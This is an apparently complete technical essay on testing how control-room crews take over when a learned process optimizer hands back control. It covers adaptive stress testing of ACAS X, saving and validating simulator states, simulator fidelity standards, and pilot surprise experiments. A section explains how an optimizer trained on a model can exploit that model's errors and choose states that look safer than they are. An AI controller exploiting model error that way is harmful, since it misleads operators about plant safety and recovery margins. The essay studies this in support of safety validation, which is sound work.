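The miss distance lets the program learn from runs that nearly failed. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. Ranking failures by likelihood matters because almost any system can fail if the disturbances are extreme enough. For example, a car cannot avoid every oncoming driver who swerves at the last moment.

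Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program started from 100 encounters, ran 2,000 search iterations for each, and found a failure in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found no failures.

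The optimizer would be the system under test, and the disturbances might include changes in feed composition, lower steam pressure or a drifting sensor. The simulator would save the state at intervals, measure the time available from it, then restore it and continue. A failure could be any state with less than ten minutes available, and the miss distance would be the number of minutes above ten. To find the shortest time, testers could use a reward that depends on a failure's severity as well as its likelihood, as in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). Operators could also suggest where to look. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes a search that uses critical states named by experts.

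The optimizer runs the plant throughout the search, so if the starting point is realistic, the search reaches only states the optimizer could steer the plant into. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the aircraft in one of their near collisions would ever have got into their initial positions. Starting each search from a logged state largely avoids that problem, though an error in the simulator could still produce a dangerous state that the real plant would never reach.

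No crew could sit through such a search, which took 200,000 iterations in the ACAS X experiment. Lee and colleagues replaced the pilots with a simple rule that carried out the first instruction perfectly after five seconds and later ones after three. A search based on the time available leaves out the operators, so it will miss a state that allows an hour but confuses everyone, and it may select one that allows five minutes but needs only one obvious action. Crews still have to do drills from the states it finds.

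### Failures found and failure rates

Lee and colleagues searched deliberately for failures, so the 18 they found in 100 encounters do not show how often aircraft with ACAS X nearly collide. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated almost six million encounters with a later version, the rate was about 2 in 10,000. Finding no failures would not have proved the system safe either, because in the other 82 encounters the researchers could not tell whether a collision was unreachable or the program had missed it.

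*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. Methods that only look for failures tend to converge on a single one, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Ten "worst" states may therefore be small variations of one state, so testers should group similar states before booking crews.

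A search can estimate the failure rate if it tracks how probable each disturbance was. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method for finding failures, identifying the most likely one, and estimating the overall probability of failure. But such methods need a believable model of the disturbances and many simulated runs, which are slow and expensive when each run is a drill with people.

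Testers can get part of the benefit by weighting. Suppose they draw 1,000 states at random from the log and let the computer measure the time available in each. In 90 per cent of them the crew would have more than an hour, in 9 per cent between ten minutes and an hour, and in 1 per cent less than ten minutes. Crews then do ten drills from randomly chosen states in each group and fail none, two and six of them. Pooling the results gives 8 failures in 30, or 27 per cent, which is far too high because the testers deliberately drilled so many short-time states. Weighting each group by its share of the log gives:

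0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.024

So about 2.4 per cent of takeovers at random moments would fail. With ten drills in each group, this is only a rough figure.

### What a saved state must contain

A saved state has to include trends as well as readings, because two plants with the same readings can need quite different handling. If a tank is at 50 per cent and trips at 80, the crew has no deadline while the level is steady, but only 15 minutes if it is rising by two points a minute.

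The control system also has a memory. An ordinary feedback controller adds up its past errors and uses the total to help set the valve. If testers load the right measurements but reset that total to zero, the valve may jump at takeover for a reason unrelated to the optimizer or the crew. Timers matter too. Luo and colleagues' controller could not cycle a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. If operators must follow the same rule, they can restart a chiller that stopped three hours ago but not one that has just stopped.

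The process itself also retains some effects of past operation. Zhu and colleagues gave their polyol controller a neural network with memory because the current measurements alone do not determine how a batch will develop. Luo and colleagues discarded two hours of data after every switch between controllers so that they would not attribute one controller's effects to the other. A state logged half an hour after the optimizer started may therefore result largely from the previous controller's actions. If testers cannot access the memory of a supplier's software, they can return to a state by replaying everything that led up to it, as Lee and colleagues did with the collision-avoidance program.

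Testers also have to save the disturbance under way and decide how it continues. If steam pressure began to fall five minutes before takeover, the crew's chances depend heavily on whether it keeps falling or recovers. For a state from the log, the natural choice is to use the plant's record of the following hour.

### Why the optimizer stopped

Takeovers are more likely at some points in an optimizer's running time than at others. In the buildings Luo and colleagues describe, the rule-based system took back control if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no action that satisfied every constraint. Staff could also switch the learned controller off if its recommendations made them uneasy. Google's system also gives up control automatically when it violates a safety constraint.

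All of these are more likely when the plant is already in trouble. A loss of steam can push a column towards a limit, cause the optimizer to drop out and leave the crew with a column that is short of steam. A failed level transmitter can also cause the optimizer to drop out, and it takes away the reading the crew most needs. In the buildings and data centres, conventional controls took over, so these cases don't show how people would have coped. But in a plant without an adequate automatic fallback, the operators would have to handle the same upset themselves.

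This link between upset and takeover can change the result a great deal. In the weighting example, states with less than ten minutes available made up 1 per cent of running time. Suppose that they account for 20 per cent of takeovers, and the middle group for another 20. The same 30 drills then give:

0.60 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.2 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.16

The estimated failure rate is now 16 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent, although the crews performed no differently. Testers should therefore draw a second sample from the moments when the optimizer actually dropped out. If the log contains too few of these moments, testers can run the optimizer on the simulator with realistic disturbances until its own drop-out rules stop it, then start the drills from that state.

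### A small test matrix

Using a matrix ensures that testers deliberately choose which states, disturbances and reasons for takeover to combine. In this example for a distillation column, F is a familiar state, T is a typical state chosen by the optimizer, and S is the state with the shortest time available.

| Reason for takeover | No disturbance | Dip in steam supply | Level transmitter reads low |
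|---|---|---|---|
| Operators switch the optimizer off | F, T, S | F, T, S | F, T, S |
| Connection to the optimizer fails | F, T, S | F, T, S | F, T, S |
| Optimizer drops out at a limit | none | F, T, S | F, T, S |

One cell is empty because a drop-out at a limit with nothing wrong would be hard to explain, which leaves 24 combinations. If eight crews each did all of them at 45 minutes a run, the test would take 192 runs and 144 hours of simulator time. Testing all 150 combinations of ten states, five disturbances and three reasons would take the same crews 1,200 runs and 900 hours, and after that many runs a takeover would no longer surprise them.

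Testers can first run every combination with nobody acting, which takes only computer time. They can then give the crews mostly the combinations in which the plant crosses a limit, plus a few slow ones that look confusing. They should report these drills separately from the random sample because they chose the combinations themselves, so the share of failures can't be read as a failure rate.

### Recording the optimizer's version

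A set of test states is specific to the optimizer that produced it, and optimizers change quickly. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day. During the trials they also relaxed constraints that had proved too tight, and engineers several times changed the software that passed the optimizer's commands to the equipment. The controller used 5 per cent of its decisions to explore promising actions with uncertain outcomes, so even one day's log mixed routine operation with experiments. Google at first confined its system to a narrow operating range, which Gamble and Gao expected to widen later.

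Each saved state therefore needs a record of the trained model, the date of its last training data, its bounds and constraints, its exploration setting and the versions of the surrounding software. The record should include the bounds even if the model's name stays the same, because in the polyol study changing the bounds alone produced a different way of running the batch.

After an update to the optimizer, testers can feed the same logged disturbances to the old and new versions and compare how much time each leaves operators. They can also search for cases where the versions differ. Lee and colleagues' differential stress testing runs two simulators side by side and rewards failures that occur in only one. Over 2,700 encounters, it found 10 in which only the ACAS X prototype led to a near collision and, with the roles swapped, 22 in which only the older system did. Testers at a plant could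 use the same method to find states in which an update has left operators with less time, and crews could do drills from those first.

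## Loading a state into the simulator and checking that it can be trusted there

A plant's log contains only what its instruments measured, but a simulator needs a value for every quantity in its model. To start a drill from a logged state, testers must work out the missing values and make them consistent with the measured ones. They must then check whether the simulator behaves like the plant in that state, where engineers may never have tested it.

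### Rebuilding the state

Plant readings rarely agree with one another. Suppose the flow meters on a distillation column show 100 tonnes an hour going in and 60 and 43 coming out. If testers load those figures, the simulated column will lose 3 tonnes an hour, whatever the real one was doing. The usual remedy is data reconciliation, which finds the values *x̂*ᵢ that satisfy the mass and energy balances while staying as close as possible to the readings *y*ᵢ. It minimizes

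Σᵢ ((*x̂*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ)²

where *σ*ᵢ is the typical error of instrument *i*, so the readings of good instruments change less than those of poor ones. With three equally accurate meters and a steady level, the result is 101 in and 59 and 42 out.

But the column may really have been losing 3 tonnes an hour. The balances therefore have to include any change in its contents, which testers can estimate from the recorded level. If they assume a steady state, they may remove the trend that determines how long the crew has to act.

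Reconciliation can also reveal a faulty instrument, and testers should reproduce the fault in the simulator. The chiller thermometer in Luo and colleagues' trial read 2°F too high. A drill starting from that state would need to use the true temperature in the model but show the high reading on the screen, because that is what operators in the plant would see.

Testers next need values for the quantities that nobody measures, such as the composition on each tray of a column, the activity of a catalyst or the dirt in a heat exchanger. They can start the simulator several hours before the chosen moment, feed it the recorded valve positions and disturbances, and adjust the unmeasured values until the calculated readings follow the recorded ones. More than one set of values may fit. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and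 colleagues, 2026) describes a heating network at a German research factory where each hot-water store has three thermometers. The water settles into layers of different temperature, so three readings cannot show accurately how much heat a store contains, and two stores with the same readings could run out at different times. Where such a difference would change the crew's deadline, testers should prepare a version of the state for each possibility.

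The controllers also need their outputs and memory. For a common type of feedback controller,

valve position = *K* × *e* + *I*

where *K* is the controller's gain, *e* is the present error and *I* is the part built up from past errors. The log contains the valve position and the error, so testers can calculate *I*. If the valve is 40 per cent open, the gain is 2 and the error is 3 points, *I* must be 34. With *I* left at zero, the valve would move to 6 per cent as soon as the simulation started. Testers must also restore each controller's mode (automatic or manual), the optimizer's last setpoints and any running timers.

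Even then, small inconsistencies remain, and pressures and flows may jump in the first simulated seconds. Testers can hold the slow quantities, such as levels, temperatures and compositions, at their loaded values while the fast ones settle. They should then release the slow quantities and save the state. If they instead let the whole model run until nothing changes, they'll have a steady state that the optimizer never produced.

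The last step is to compare the simulator's drift with the plant's. The log normally continues after the chosen moment, because the optimizer kept running the real plant. Testers can feed the next half hour of recorded valve positions into the simulator and see whether levels, temperatures and pressures change at the recorded rates. The simulated feedback loops should be off during this comparison, because a level controller will hold the level at its setpoint even when the model's flows are wrong, and the error will show only in the valve position.

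### A saved snapshot or a live optimizer

The result is a saved starting condition. *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training* (Elliott, 1980), a draft revision of the American standard for nuclear simulators, calls this a snapshot. Every crew can start from the same snapshot, but on its own it contains no record of what happened earlier. Operators judge a plant largely from its trend displays, so a crew that takes over with blank trends lacks information it would have in the control room. Testers should also load the trends and alarms from the preceding hours.

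The alternative is to connect the optimizer to the simulator and let it run until takeover, which the Shell Scotford team's set-up would have allowed. Trends, hidden quantities and controller memory are then consistent from the start, and the crew can watch the optimizer work as it would on a normal shift. But the optimizer responds to simulated readings, so errors in the model can lead it to states it would not reach in the plant. In Lademann and colleagues' tests, the same learned controller ran the heat-and-power units for an average of 4.4 hours at a time in simulation and 10.8 hours in the real network. The simulated test lasted 90 days and the real one three days, so some of the gap may come from different conditions. Still, a tester relying on the simulation would have expected far more starts and stops than occurred.

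Live runs may also differ from crew to crew if the optimizer explores at random. Testers can avoid this by combining the methods. They rebuild the state as it was an hour before the planned takeover, run the optimizer on the simulator for that hour, and save a snapshot at the end, including trends. Every crew then starts from that snapshot. If the simulated hour differs from the plant's log, testers learn of a possible model error before booking a crew.

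### Four kinds of fidelity

O'Hara and Wachtel, in *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish physical fidelity (the appearance and layout of alarms, displays and controls) from functional fidelity (how the displays and controls respond and how accurately the model represents the process). For a takeover drill, it helps to consider the process and its control system separately, and to add the conditions in which people work, because errors in each distort different measurements.

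| Fidelity of | Example of a mismatch | Measurements most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The simulated reactor cools faster than the real one | Time available; whether the crew reaches the end state |
| Controls | A simulated loop lacks a limit that the real one has | Plant behaviour just after takeover; number of actions needed |
| Screens | A trend takes longer to find than in the control room | Diagnosis time; errors; situation awareness |
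| Working conditions | Nobody telephones, and field operators respond at once | Time required; workload |

A small error in the simulator's physics can make the time available badly wrong, because how fast a vessel fills depends on the difference between inflow and outflow. Suppose 100 tonnes an hour enter a vessel, 94 leave, and there is room for 2 more tonnes before a trip. The crew has 20 minutes, but would appear to have 29 if the simulator's outflow were 2 per cent too high, or 15 if it were 2 per cent too low.

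Cheaper simulators simplify some of the details that matter most in a takeover drill. According to Cuypers and colleagues, BASF's mid-fidelity systems may merge chemical reactions into a few representative ones and only approximate how slowly equipment heats up and cools down. That may be good enough for lessons in normal operation, but in a takeover the speed of heating can determine how long the crew has. The same systems reproduce only selected functions of the real control screens, which engineers rebuild from screenshots, so a crew might lose time looking for a function that exists only in the plant.

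Working conditions are harder to copy. Elliott's draft suggests simulating turbine noise, flooring and lighting where practical, and requires that the crew be able to communicate with an instructor who plays the staff outside the control room. O'Hara and Wachtel accept simpler simulation of actions outside the control room, depending on how important, complex and time-sensitive those actions are. An instructor who plays a field operator in a takeover drill should therefore wait as long as a real operator would take to reach a valve.

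Comparing the test run with one started from a familiar state removes some of these distortions. Clumsy screens and a quiet room affect both runs, so their effects largely cancel out. Errors in the physics may remain, because the model can be accurate in familiar conditions and wrong in the optimizer's. The comparison would then show a difference caused by the simulator rather than the crew.

### The validated range

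A simulator's validated range is the set of conditions in which engineers have checked its behaviour against plant data. Most of that data comes from ordinary operation. A plant still under construction has no such data, and Cuypers and colleagues say that engineers then check the simulator against the design calculations for steady operation. Those calculations do not cover how fast the plant will change after a disturbance.

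The most detailed published rules come from nuclear power, in the standard ANSI/ANS-3.5. The American Nuclear Society (2019) dates its first edition to January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The action plan after the accident called for a study of training simulators and for requirements to correct specific weaknesses. According to the NRC, the study appeared in June 1980, and new requirements followed in April 1981 with Regulatory Guide 1.149. Elliott, at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied the reactor, sent out his draft between the accident and the guide. The draft required simulators to reproduce at least 75 abnormal and emergency conditions, including large and small coolant leaks with a demonstration of saturation, the condition in which the coolant starts to boil. Operators at Three Mile Island had misread a small leak with boiling coolant.

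The draft set its tightest tolerances for the conditions in which a reactor usually runs. In steady operation, the simulator's most important readings had to be within 2 per cent of the plant's, and less important ones within 10 per cent. At full power and under automatic control, the simulator's calculated values could not drift by more than 2 per cent in an hour. During a disturbance, readings had to change in the right direction and by the right amount, and the simulator had to sound an alarm or trip equipment when, and only when, the plant would.

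Later practice was looser for disturbances. In 2003 and 2004, the NRC answered plant operators' questions about the 1998 edition of the standard. Certain steady readings still had to be within 2 per cent, but in a malfunction, readings only had to move in the expected direction, and alarms and automatic actions had to be correct. Where no plant data existed, engineers could compare the simulator with their best estimate of the plant's response. For events deep in the emergency procedures, the NRC accepted that comparing charts in detail might not be practical and asked for at least an expert review.

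This makes sense for training, because a crew can learn to recognize a leak and follow the right procedure even if the simulated pressure falls somewhat too slowly. It is much weaker support for a measured time margin, because a simulator could move every reading in the right direction and sound every alarm but still give the crew twice as long to respond as the plant would.

The current edition is still ANSI's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2018), which the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) proposed to endorse. The standard covers only nuclear control rooms, so a chemical company would have to set its own tolerances.

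A validation can also test a model of the right plant but compare the wrong quantities. To train their controller, Lademann and colleagues used a calibrated model of the heating network, which has two heat-and-power units, a boiler and two hot-water stores. Over two days, the simulated totals differed from the measured ones by 6 per cent for electricity and 5 per cent for gas. That may be accurate enough for comparing energy costs, but at a steady rate of use, a model could miss half an hour's gas and change the two-day total by only about 1 per cent. If it used too much gas in one hour and too little in the next, the errors would cancel. A crew that had just taken over would also be watching temperatures, and energy totals give little information about those.

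After calibration, several of the model's adjustable parameters were at the edge of the range that the engineers had allowed, which the researchers take as a sign of remaining errors in the model or the measurements. A parameter can end up there because it is compensating for some other error. For example, an exaggerated heat loss could offset a faulty meter during the calibration period but make the model's results wrong in another state.

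Testers can check whether a state lies within the validated range with the same distance calculation they use for familiarity, replacing the manual records with the validation data. The two results can differ. After a year with the optimizer in charge, the plant has plenty of data from states that the crew has never run by hand, and engineers can use it to check the simulator there. But this data mostly shows how the plant responds to the optimizer's moves. If the optimizer always raises steam and reflux together, engineers cannot tell from the data what each does alone, and a crew might well change only one.

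### When the optimizer trained on a similar model

Random errors in a model become systematic when an optimizer chooses by the model's predictions. Suppose ten operating points really use the same amount of steam, and the model's predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. An optimizer that picks the lowest prediction will, on average, pick one that is about 3 per cent too low, because the smallest of ten such errors lies about 1.5 standard deviations below zero. The more points it can choose from, the larger the average error in the one it picks. This exploitation of model error requires no intention, because the optimizer is more likely to choose a state if the model makes that state look better than it is.

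The same error can make the chosen state look easy to recover from. If a reactor model overestimates how well the cooling jacket removes heat, an optimizer trained on it might run the reactor with little spare cooling. A crew would easily bring the temperature down on a simulator that uses the same jacket equation, but might not be able to in the plant.

The gap between simulation and reality in Lademann and colleagues' study looks like what exploitation would produce. The learned controller's operating costs were 18 per cent lower than those of the existing rules in simulation, but almost 4 per cent higher in the real network. By the researchers' measure, the supply temperature fell short of its target by 0.9 degrees in simulation and 3.5 in the plant under the learned controller, and by 1.1 in both under the rules.

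However, the study didn't test for exploitation. Each controller's real trial lasted three days, and the two trials began from different conditions. The learned controller did some odd things, such as repeatedly charging and discharging one store and never starting the second heat-and-power unit. The researchers attribute these mainly to a lack of forecasts, the weighting of the goals in its reward and too little weight on future rewards.

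A plant could test for exploitation more directly by comparing the model's errors in the states where the optimizer usually runs the plant with its errors in other states. If the model consistently predicts too little steam in the optimizer's usual states, but errs in both directions elsewhere, exploitation is a likely cause. Some optimizers also continue to learn from the plant itself, as the chiller controller did in Luo and colleagues' trial. The plant's data can then correct an over-optimistic prediction of energy use, but it may not correct the model's predictions of what happens during a takeover, because it may contain no takeovers.

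### The Boeing 737 stall models

Aviation researchers have tested how much it matters when a simulator goes beyond its validated range. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. US airlines had to begin training pilots to recover from full stalls by early 2019, but simulator models were reliable mainly up to the stall warning, the "stick shaker" that vibrates the control column. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues compared ways of extending the models past that point, using a Boeing 737-800 simulator belonging to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

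They used four models, all based on the one supplied with the simulator:

- The Unmodified model was the supplied one. It represented a perfectly symmetrical aircraft, which hardly rolls in a stall with the wings level.
- The Specific model came from Boeing, which used flight data from hundreds of full stalls and added random rolling similar to that in the flights.
- The Representative model used no flight data for the stall. Its developers combined computed aerodynamics, scaled wind-tunnel results from similar aircraft and the advice of a test pilot who had often stalled 737s.
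- A fourth version added Boeing's random roll to the Unmodified model, as a cheap way to gain some realism.

Nine test pilots flew all four models without knowing which was which. All but one had stalled a 737 or its naval version. They rated 13 statements about each model, and the ratings showed a statistically significant difference between models on only one, about how much the aircraft rolled. The pilots disagreed widely. For the same model and manoeuvre, one pilot rated usefulness in training 1 on a seven-point scale and another rated it 6. At low altitude, three pilots gave the Unmodified model a 6 or 7 for strong rolling, although it had none built in. A plant that relies on experienced operators to judge whether a simulator "feels right" could expect similar disagreement.

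The researchers then divided 45 airline pilots into three groups of 15. Each group trained on a different model (Unmodified, Representative or Specific) until an instructor judged the pilots proficient. All 45 then took a check on the Specific model, which the researchers treated as the truth. On average, each group reached the higher of the instructors' two performance standards, and the groups did not differ significantly in ratings or in the number of repeated stalls. Recovery time differed in the low-altitude stall, where the Representative and Specific groups' averages were 2.8 seconds apart. It did not differ in the high-altitude stall, although pilots who had trained on the Unmodified model noticed that the check felt different.

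Schroeder and colleagues conclude that a model built from theory, wind-tunnel data and expert opinion appears feasible for training when flight data are unavailable. This is encouraging for plants, because engineers could extend a process model in a similar way with known chemistry, laboratory tests and equipment data. But the Representative model also depended on a pilot who had stalled the real aircraft many times, and a plant may have nobody who has ever taken over from the state the optimizer leaves it in.

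The lack of differences is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had not calculated the experiment's chance of detecting a real difference (its statistical power). With 15 pilots in each group, a comparison of two groups has at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about one standard deviation or more. Training everyone to the same standard may also have evened out differences in what the pilots had learned from the models. The "truth" was another simulator model, so the check did not show how the pilots would have performed in a real aircraft.

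The experiment mostly measured skill after training, while a takeover drill measures performance on the simulator itself. The results for performance on the simulator are less reassuring. In an unannounced stall, the choice of model significantly affected how far the aircraft rolled and how much altitude it lost. The researchers also suspect that testing average pilots hides the problem, and that a harsher model would reveal weaknesses in below-average ones. A plant that tests on a mild model could therefore pass the weak crews it most needs to identify.

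The simulator could not reproduce some effects, whichever model it ran. Most of the test pilots found the shaking before a stall too weak, even after the researchers had more than doubled it. One said that in the real aircraft the shaking keeps a pilot from reading the instruments. The simulator also could not reproduce the strong forces of a rough recovery, so a pilot could overcontrol without feeling it. A control-room simulator may likewise omit things that make a real upset difficult, such as an alarm from the next unit or the sound of a relief valve opening.

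### Checks near the chosen state

The best evidence about a state comes from the plant while it is there. In a step test, engineers move one valve or setpoint slightly, keep the others still and record what happens. They then make the same move on the simulator. A simple response often follows

Δ*y*(*t*) = *K*ₚ Δ*u* (1 − e^(−(*t* − *θ*)/*τ*)) for *t* > *θ*

Δ*u* is the size of the move, and Δ*y* is the change in the reading after time *t*. The plant's gain *K*ₚ determines the final size of the change, *θ* is the delay before the reading responds, and *τ* is the time the response then takes to complete 63 per cent of the change. All three matter to a crew. Suppose a column's temperature starts to move four minutes after a change in steam in the plant, but after only one minute in the simulator. An operator in the plant may conclude that the first move did nothing, make another, and overshoot.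 The simulator's faster response would prevent that mistake during a drill.

The optimizer has to hold its other outputs during the test, and any feedback loop that would counteract the move has to be in manual. The step must be large enough to stand out from ordinary fluctuations, and operations staff must agree that it is safe. Repeating it in the opposite direction shows whether the plant responds equally both ways. Step tests are informative only close to the state, so a two-point change in steam cannot show what happens when a crew cuts it by half.

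Records of past upsets can be used to test the simulator on larger movements. Engineers load the state from just before a trip or loss of feed, apply the recorded disturbance and the operators' recorded actions, and compare the peak values, the time at which each limit was crossed and the order of the alarms with the plant's records. The American Nuclear Society says that the 2009 edition of its standard introduced "post-event simulator testing" for reactors. For alarms, the NRC suggests using the instrument tolerances from the plant's calibration tests to judge whether the simulator is close enough.

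Engineers should set some upsets aside while they adjust the model, because matching a trip it was tuned on doesn't show that it can reproduce others. Most old upsets began from manual operation, so replaying them tests whether the model can reproduce violent changes, but not whether it can do so from a state the optimizer chose. Occasions when the optimizer itself dropped out are fewer but much more relevant.

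A second model helps where there are no plant data to check the simulator against. It should have a different author and, as far as possible, different equations and physical data, since two models that share a valve curve will also share its errors. Testers load the same state into both models and compare the time available to operators. If one gives 12 minutes and the other 30, testers should not average the two. The NRC considered a similar case in which a plant's new model disagreed with the old one. If the old model was known to match the best data, the new one needed more work. If the disagreement cast doubt on the old model or its data, engineers had to re-examine the evidence and, where there were no plant data, do a detailed analysis. They also had to find out whether the old model had taught operators the wrong response.

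Some uncertainty will remain, so testers should repeat drills with altered parameters. They should give a plausible range to each quantity that could affect recovery, such as heat transfer, catalyst activity and the stickiness of a valve. If calibration pushed a parameter to the edge of its range, they should question the range and look for an error elsewhere in the model. They can then run hundreds of combinations without operator intervention and pick a few for crews, including the one that leaves the least time to act. As in the other comparisons, they should use different crews or vary the order of the drills. Boeing's stall model varied its roll at random so that no two training stalls were alike, and similar variation would help keep crews from learning the quirks of one simulated plant.

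The altered drills show whether a result depends on parameters whose values the engineers don't know. If crews recover with every plausible value, the uncertainty matters little. If they recover with one value for heat transfer and fail with another, more drills cannot settle whether they would really recover. The optimizer should then not be allowed into that state until engineers have measured the heat transfer in the plant.

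## Staging a takeover the crew does not expect

Even on a perfect simulator, a crew would not behave quite as it does on an ordinary shift. Operators who report to a simulator are usually rested, have put their other work aside and are waiting for something to go wrong. In the plant, the same people might be six hours into a night shift, filling in a maintenance permit while the optimizer runs as it has for months. A crew that expects a takeover will probably notice the need for it sooner and remember the right procedure faster. Testers who ignore this will underestimate the time a takeover requires and so overestimate the time margin.

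### Startle, surprise and loss of touch

Startle is a rapid physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud alarm, and it brings a burst of stress that can disturb thinking and movement. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expected and what they observe. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that either can occur without the other. A loud noise can startle someone who knew it was coming, and a slow change can surprise someone without startling them.

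They explain why surprise impairs a person's response using the idea of a frame, the linked knowledge and procedures a person uses to interpret information. When new information does not fit the frame, the person has to find a better one before the right procedure comes to mind, and stress makes this harder. Suppose a column's temperature falls because the steam supply is failing. An operator who has spent all evening watching the optimizer save steam may take the fall for another of its odd moves. The operator may know what to do about a loss of steam but not do it, because they have not recognized that this is one.

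Bainbridge described how operators who only watch a process lose touch with it. This can affect even a crew that is neither startled nor surprised. Operators with ten minutes' warning of a takeover may still not understand why the valves are where they are.

Testers have to reproduce each of these differently. They can startle a crew with a sudden alarm and surprise it by first giving it a false expectation. Loss of touch builds up over hours of watching and months without manual practice, so no single session can reproduce it, but testers can at least avoid undoing it with practice beforehand. Landman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which pilots who had not had a refresher on stall recovery had substantial difficulty recovering from a stall. A crew that practises manual control the day before a drill has had such a refresher. O'Hara and colleagues ask for participants to train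 until their performance stops improving, but they wanted to judge a new control room. A takeover drill is meant partly to measure the operators' present skill, so crews should have only the practice the plant normally gives them.

### Flight experiments on surprise

Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when emergencies arose as they do in training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

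Landman and colleagues add that unexpected events lengthened the pilots' response times, but they note that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. An unfamiliar presentation could make an emergency harder to recognize even for a pilot who expects one. Geven stresses recognition, which he considers a learned skill. Plant operators could also have trouble recognizing a loss of steam if every exercise begins with the low-pressure alarm. An optimizer might compensate for falling steam pressure by moving other valves, and the crew's first sign of trouble could then be something else.

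Landman and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots, all men, learned a standard procedure for recovering from a stall and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice. The researchers caused it with a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while they adjusted the trim to raise the nose.

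Before one of the two stalls, the experimenters told the pilot it would come at a landmark. Before the other, they led him to believe that a different part of the study, about illusions of movement, had begun. Just before the landmark, they asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, and the stall started while he was looking away from his instruments. The order of the stalls varied between pilots.

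The researchers scored four steps of the recovery procedure. No pilot got more steps right when surprised than when forewarned. Six got the same number, six got one fewer, three got two fewer and five got three fewer, an average of 1.35 fewer. Yet every pilot recovered without coming close to a critical safety limit. Testers who recorded only whether the aircraft recovered would have seen no effect of surprise.

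The trick worked, as the pilots reported being much more surprised by the unannounced stall. They also reported being more startled, but not significantly more anxious, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats a minute in both conditions. This fits the idea that they lost time finding a new frame. One said he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and had to switch. But the pilots also had to look back at their instruments, so distraction may account for part of the difference. Some missed steps even when forewarned, and the researchers could not rule out that fully proficient pilots would resist surprise better.

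Schroeder and colleagues had earlier used a similar surprise stall on the 45 airline pilots in their comparison of simulator models. On what the researchers called a familiarization flight, the pilots flew an approach to Reagan National Airport on autopilot, expecting to take manual control at 480 feet and climb away. At 2,100 feet, the simulator added a 74-knot tailwind over five seconds. With a weaker wind, the pilots would probably have noticed the falling speed and acted before the aircraft stalled.

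All 45 pilots recovered, and all agreed or strongly agreed that the event had surprised them. Only 10 strictly followed the recovery procedure from their briefing, and 19 carried out its main step, which is to push the nose down until the stall warning stops. Of two first officers from the same airline who flew the same model, one banked less than 15 degrees and lost 610 feet, while the other banked to 73 degrees and lost 1,700 feet. The second pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and said afterwards that he did not know why. An interviewer who asked him about the procedure would have concluded that he knew it.

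Landman and colleagues point out that the FAA study had no control condition to show how much of this was due to surprise. Many of the pilots also fell short on their first announced stall, so lack of practice must explain some of the errors.

Both experiments used winds that pilots are very unlikely to meet, and both measured recoveries that last seconds and follow a fixed procedure. A plant operator with 20 minutes has time to abandon a wrong first idea, but may have no procedure for the state the optimizer left the plant in. The flight results are good reason to expect that forewarned crews will do better in a plant too, but they do not show how much better.

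### A paused start or a lead-in

The simplest way to begin a drill is to load the saved state, let the crew look at the paused screens and then start the simulator. The pause makes the drill easier because operators know something is about to happen and have time to study the plant. But they haven't seen the state develop, which makes the drill harder, and nobody can predict which effect will be larger.

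In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of starting practice stalls, using two groups of 20 airline pilots. One group slowed the aircraft themselves and watched the warnings build up before they recovered. The other group started in a paused simulator and had to recover as soon as it began to run, but they knew which stage of the stall was coming and could check the settings first. All 40 pilots then took the same unannounced test, in which a gust stalled the aircraft soon after take-off while they were adjusting the autopilot.

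The two groups reacted almost equally fast in the test, after 2.4 seconds for pilots who had watched the stalls develop and 2.5 for those who had started from a pause. Those who had watched the stalls develop tended to push the nose down less forcefully and rated the time pressure higher, at 66 out of 100 against 53. They were also slightly better at telling stalls from other situations (p = 0.072). For example, four pilots from the paused-start group mistook the shaking caused by excessive speed for a stall, and none from the other group did. The researchers see advantages in both methods and recommend using both. They call the study exploratory because they examined many measures without correcting for multiple comparisons.

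This experiment varied the start only during practice and gave everyone the same test, so the results cannot show whether a paused start in a test raises or lowers a crew's score. They do suggest that people learn to recognize a condition by watching it develop. A crew that takes over from a paused screen would miss cues that it might have picked up in the plant.

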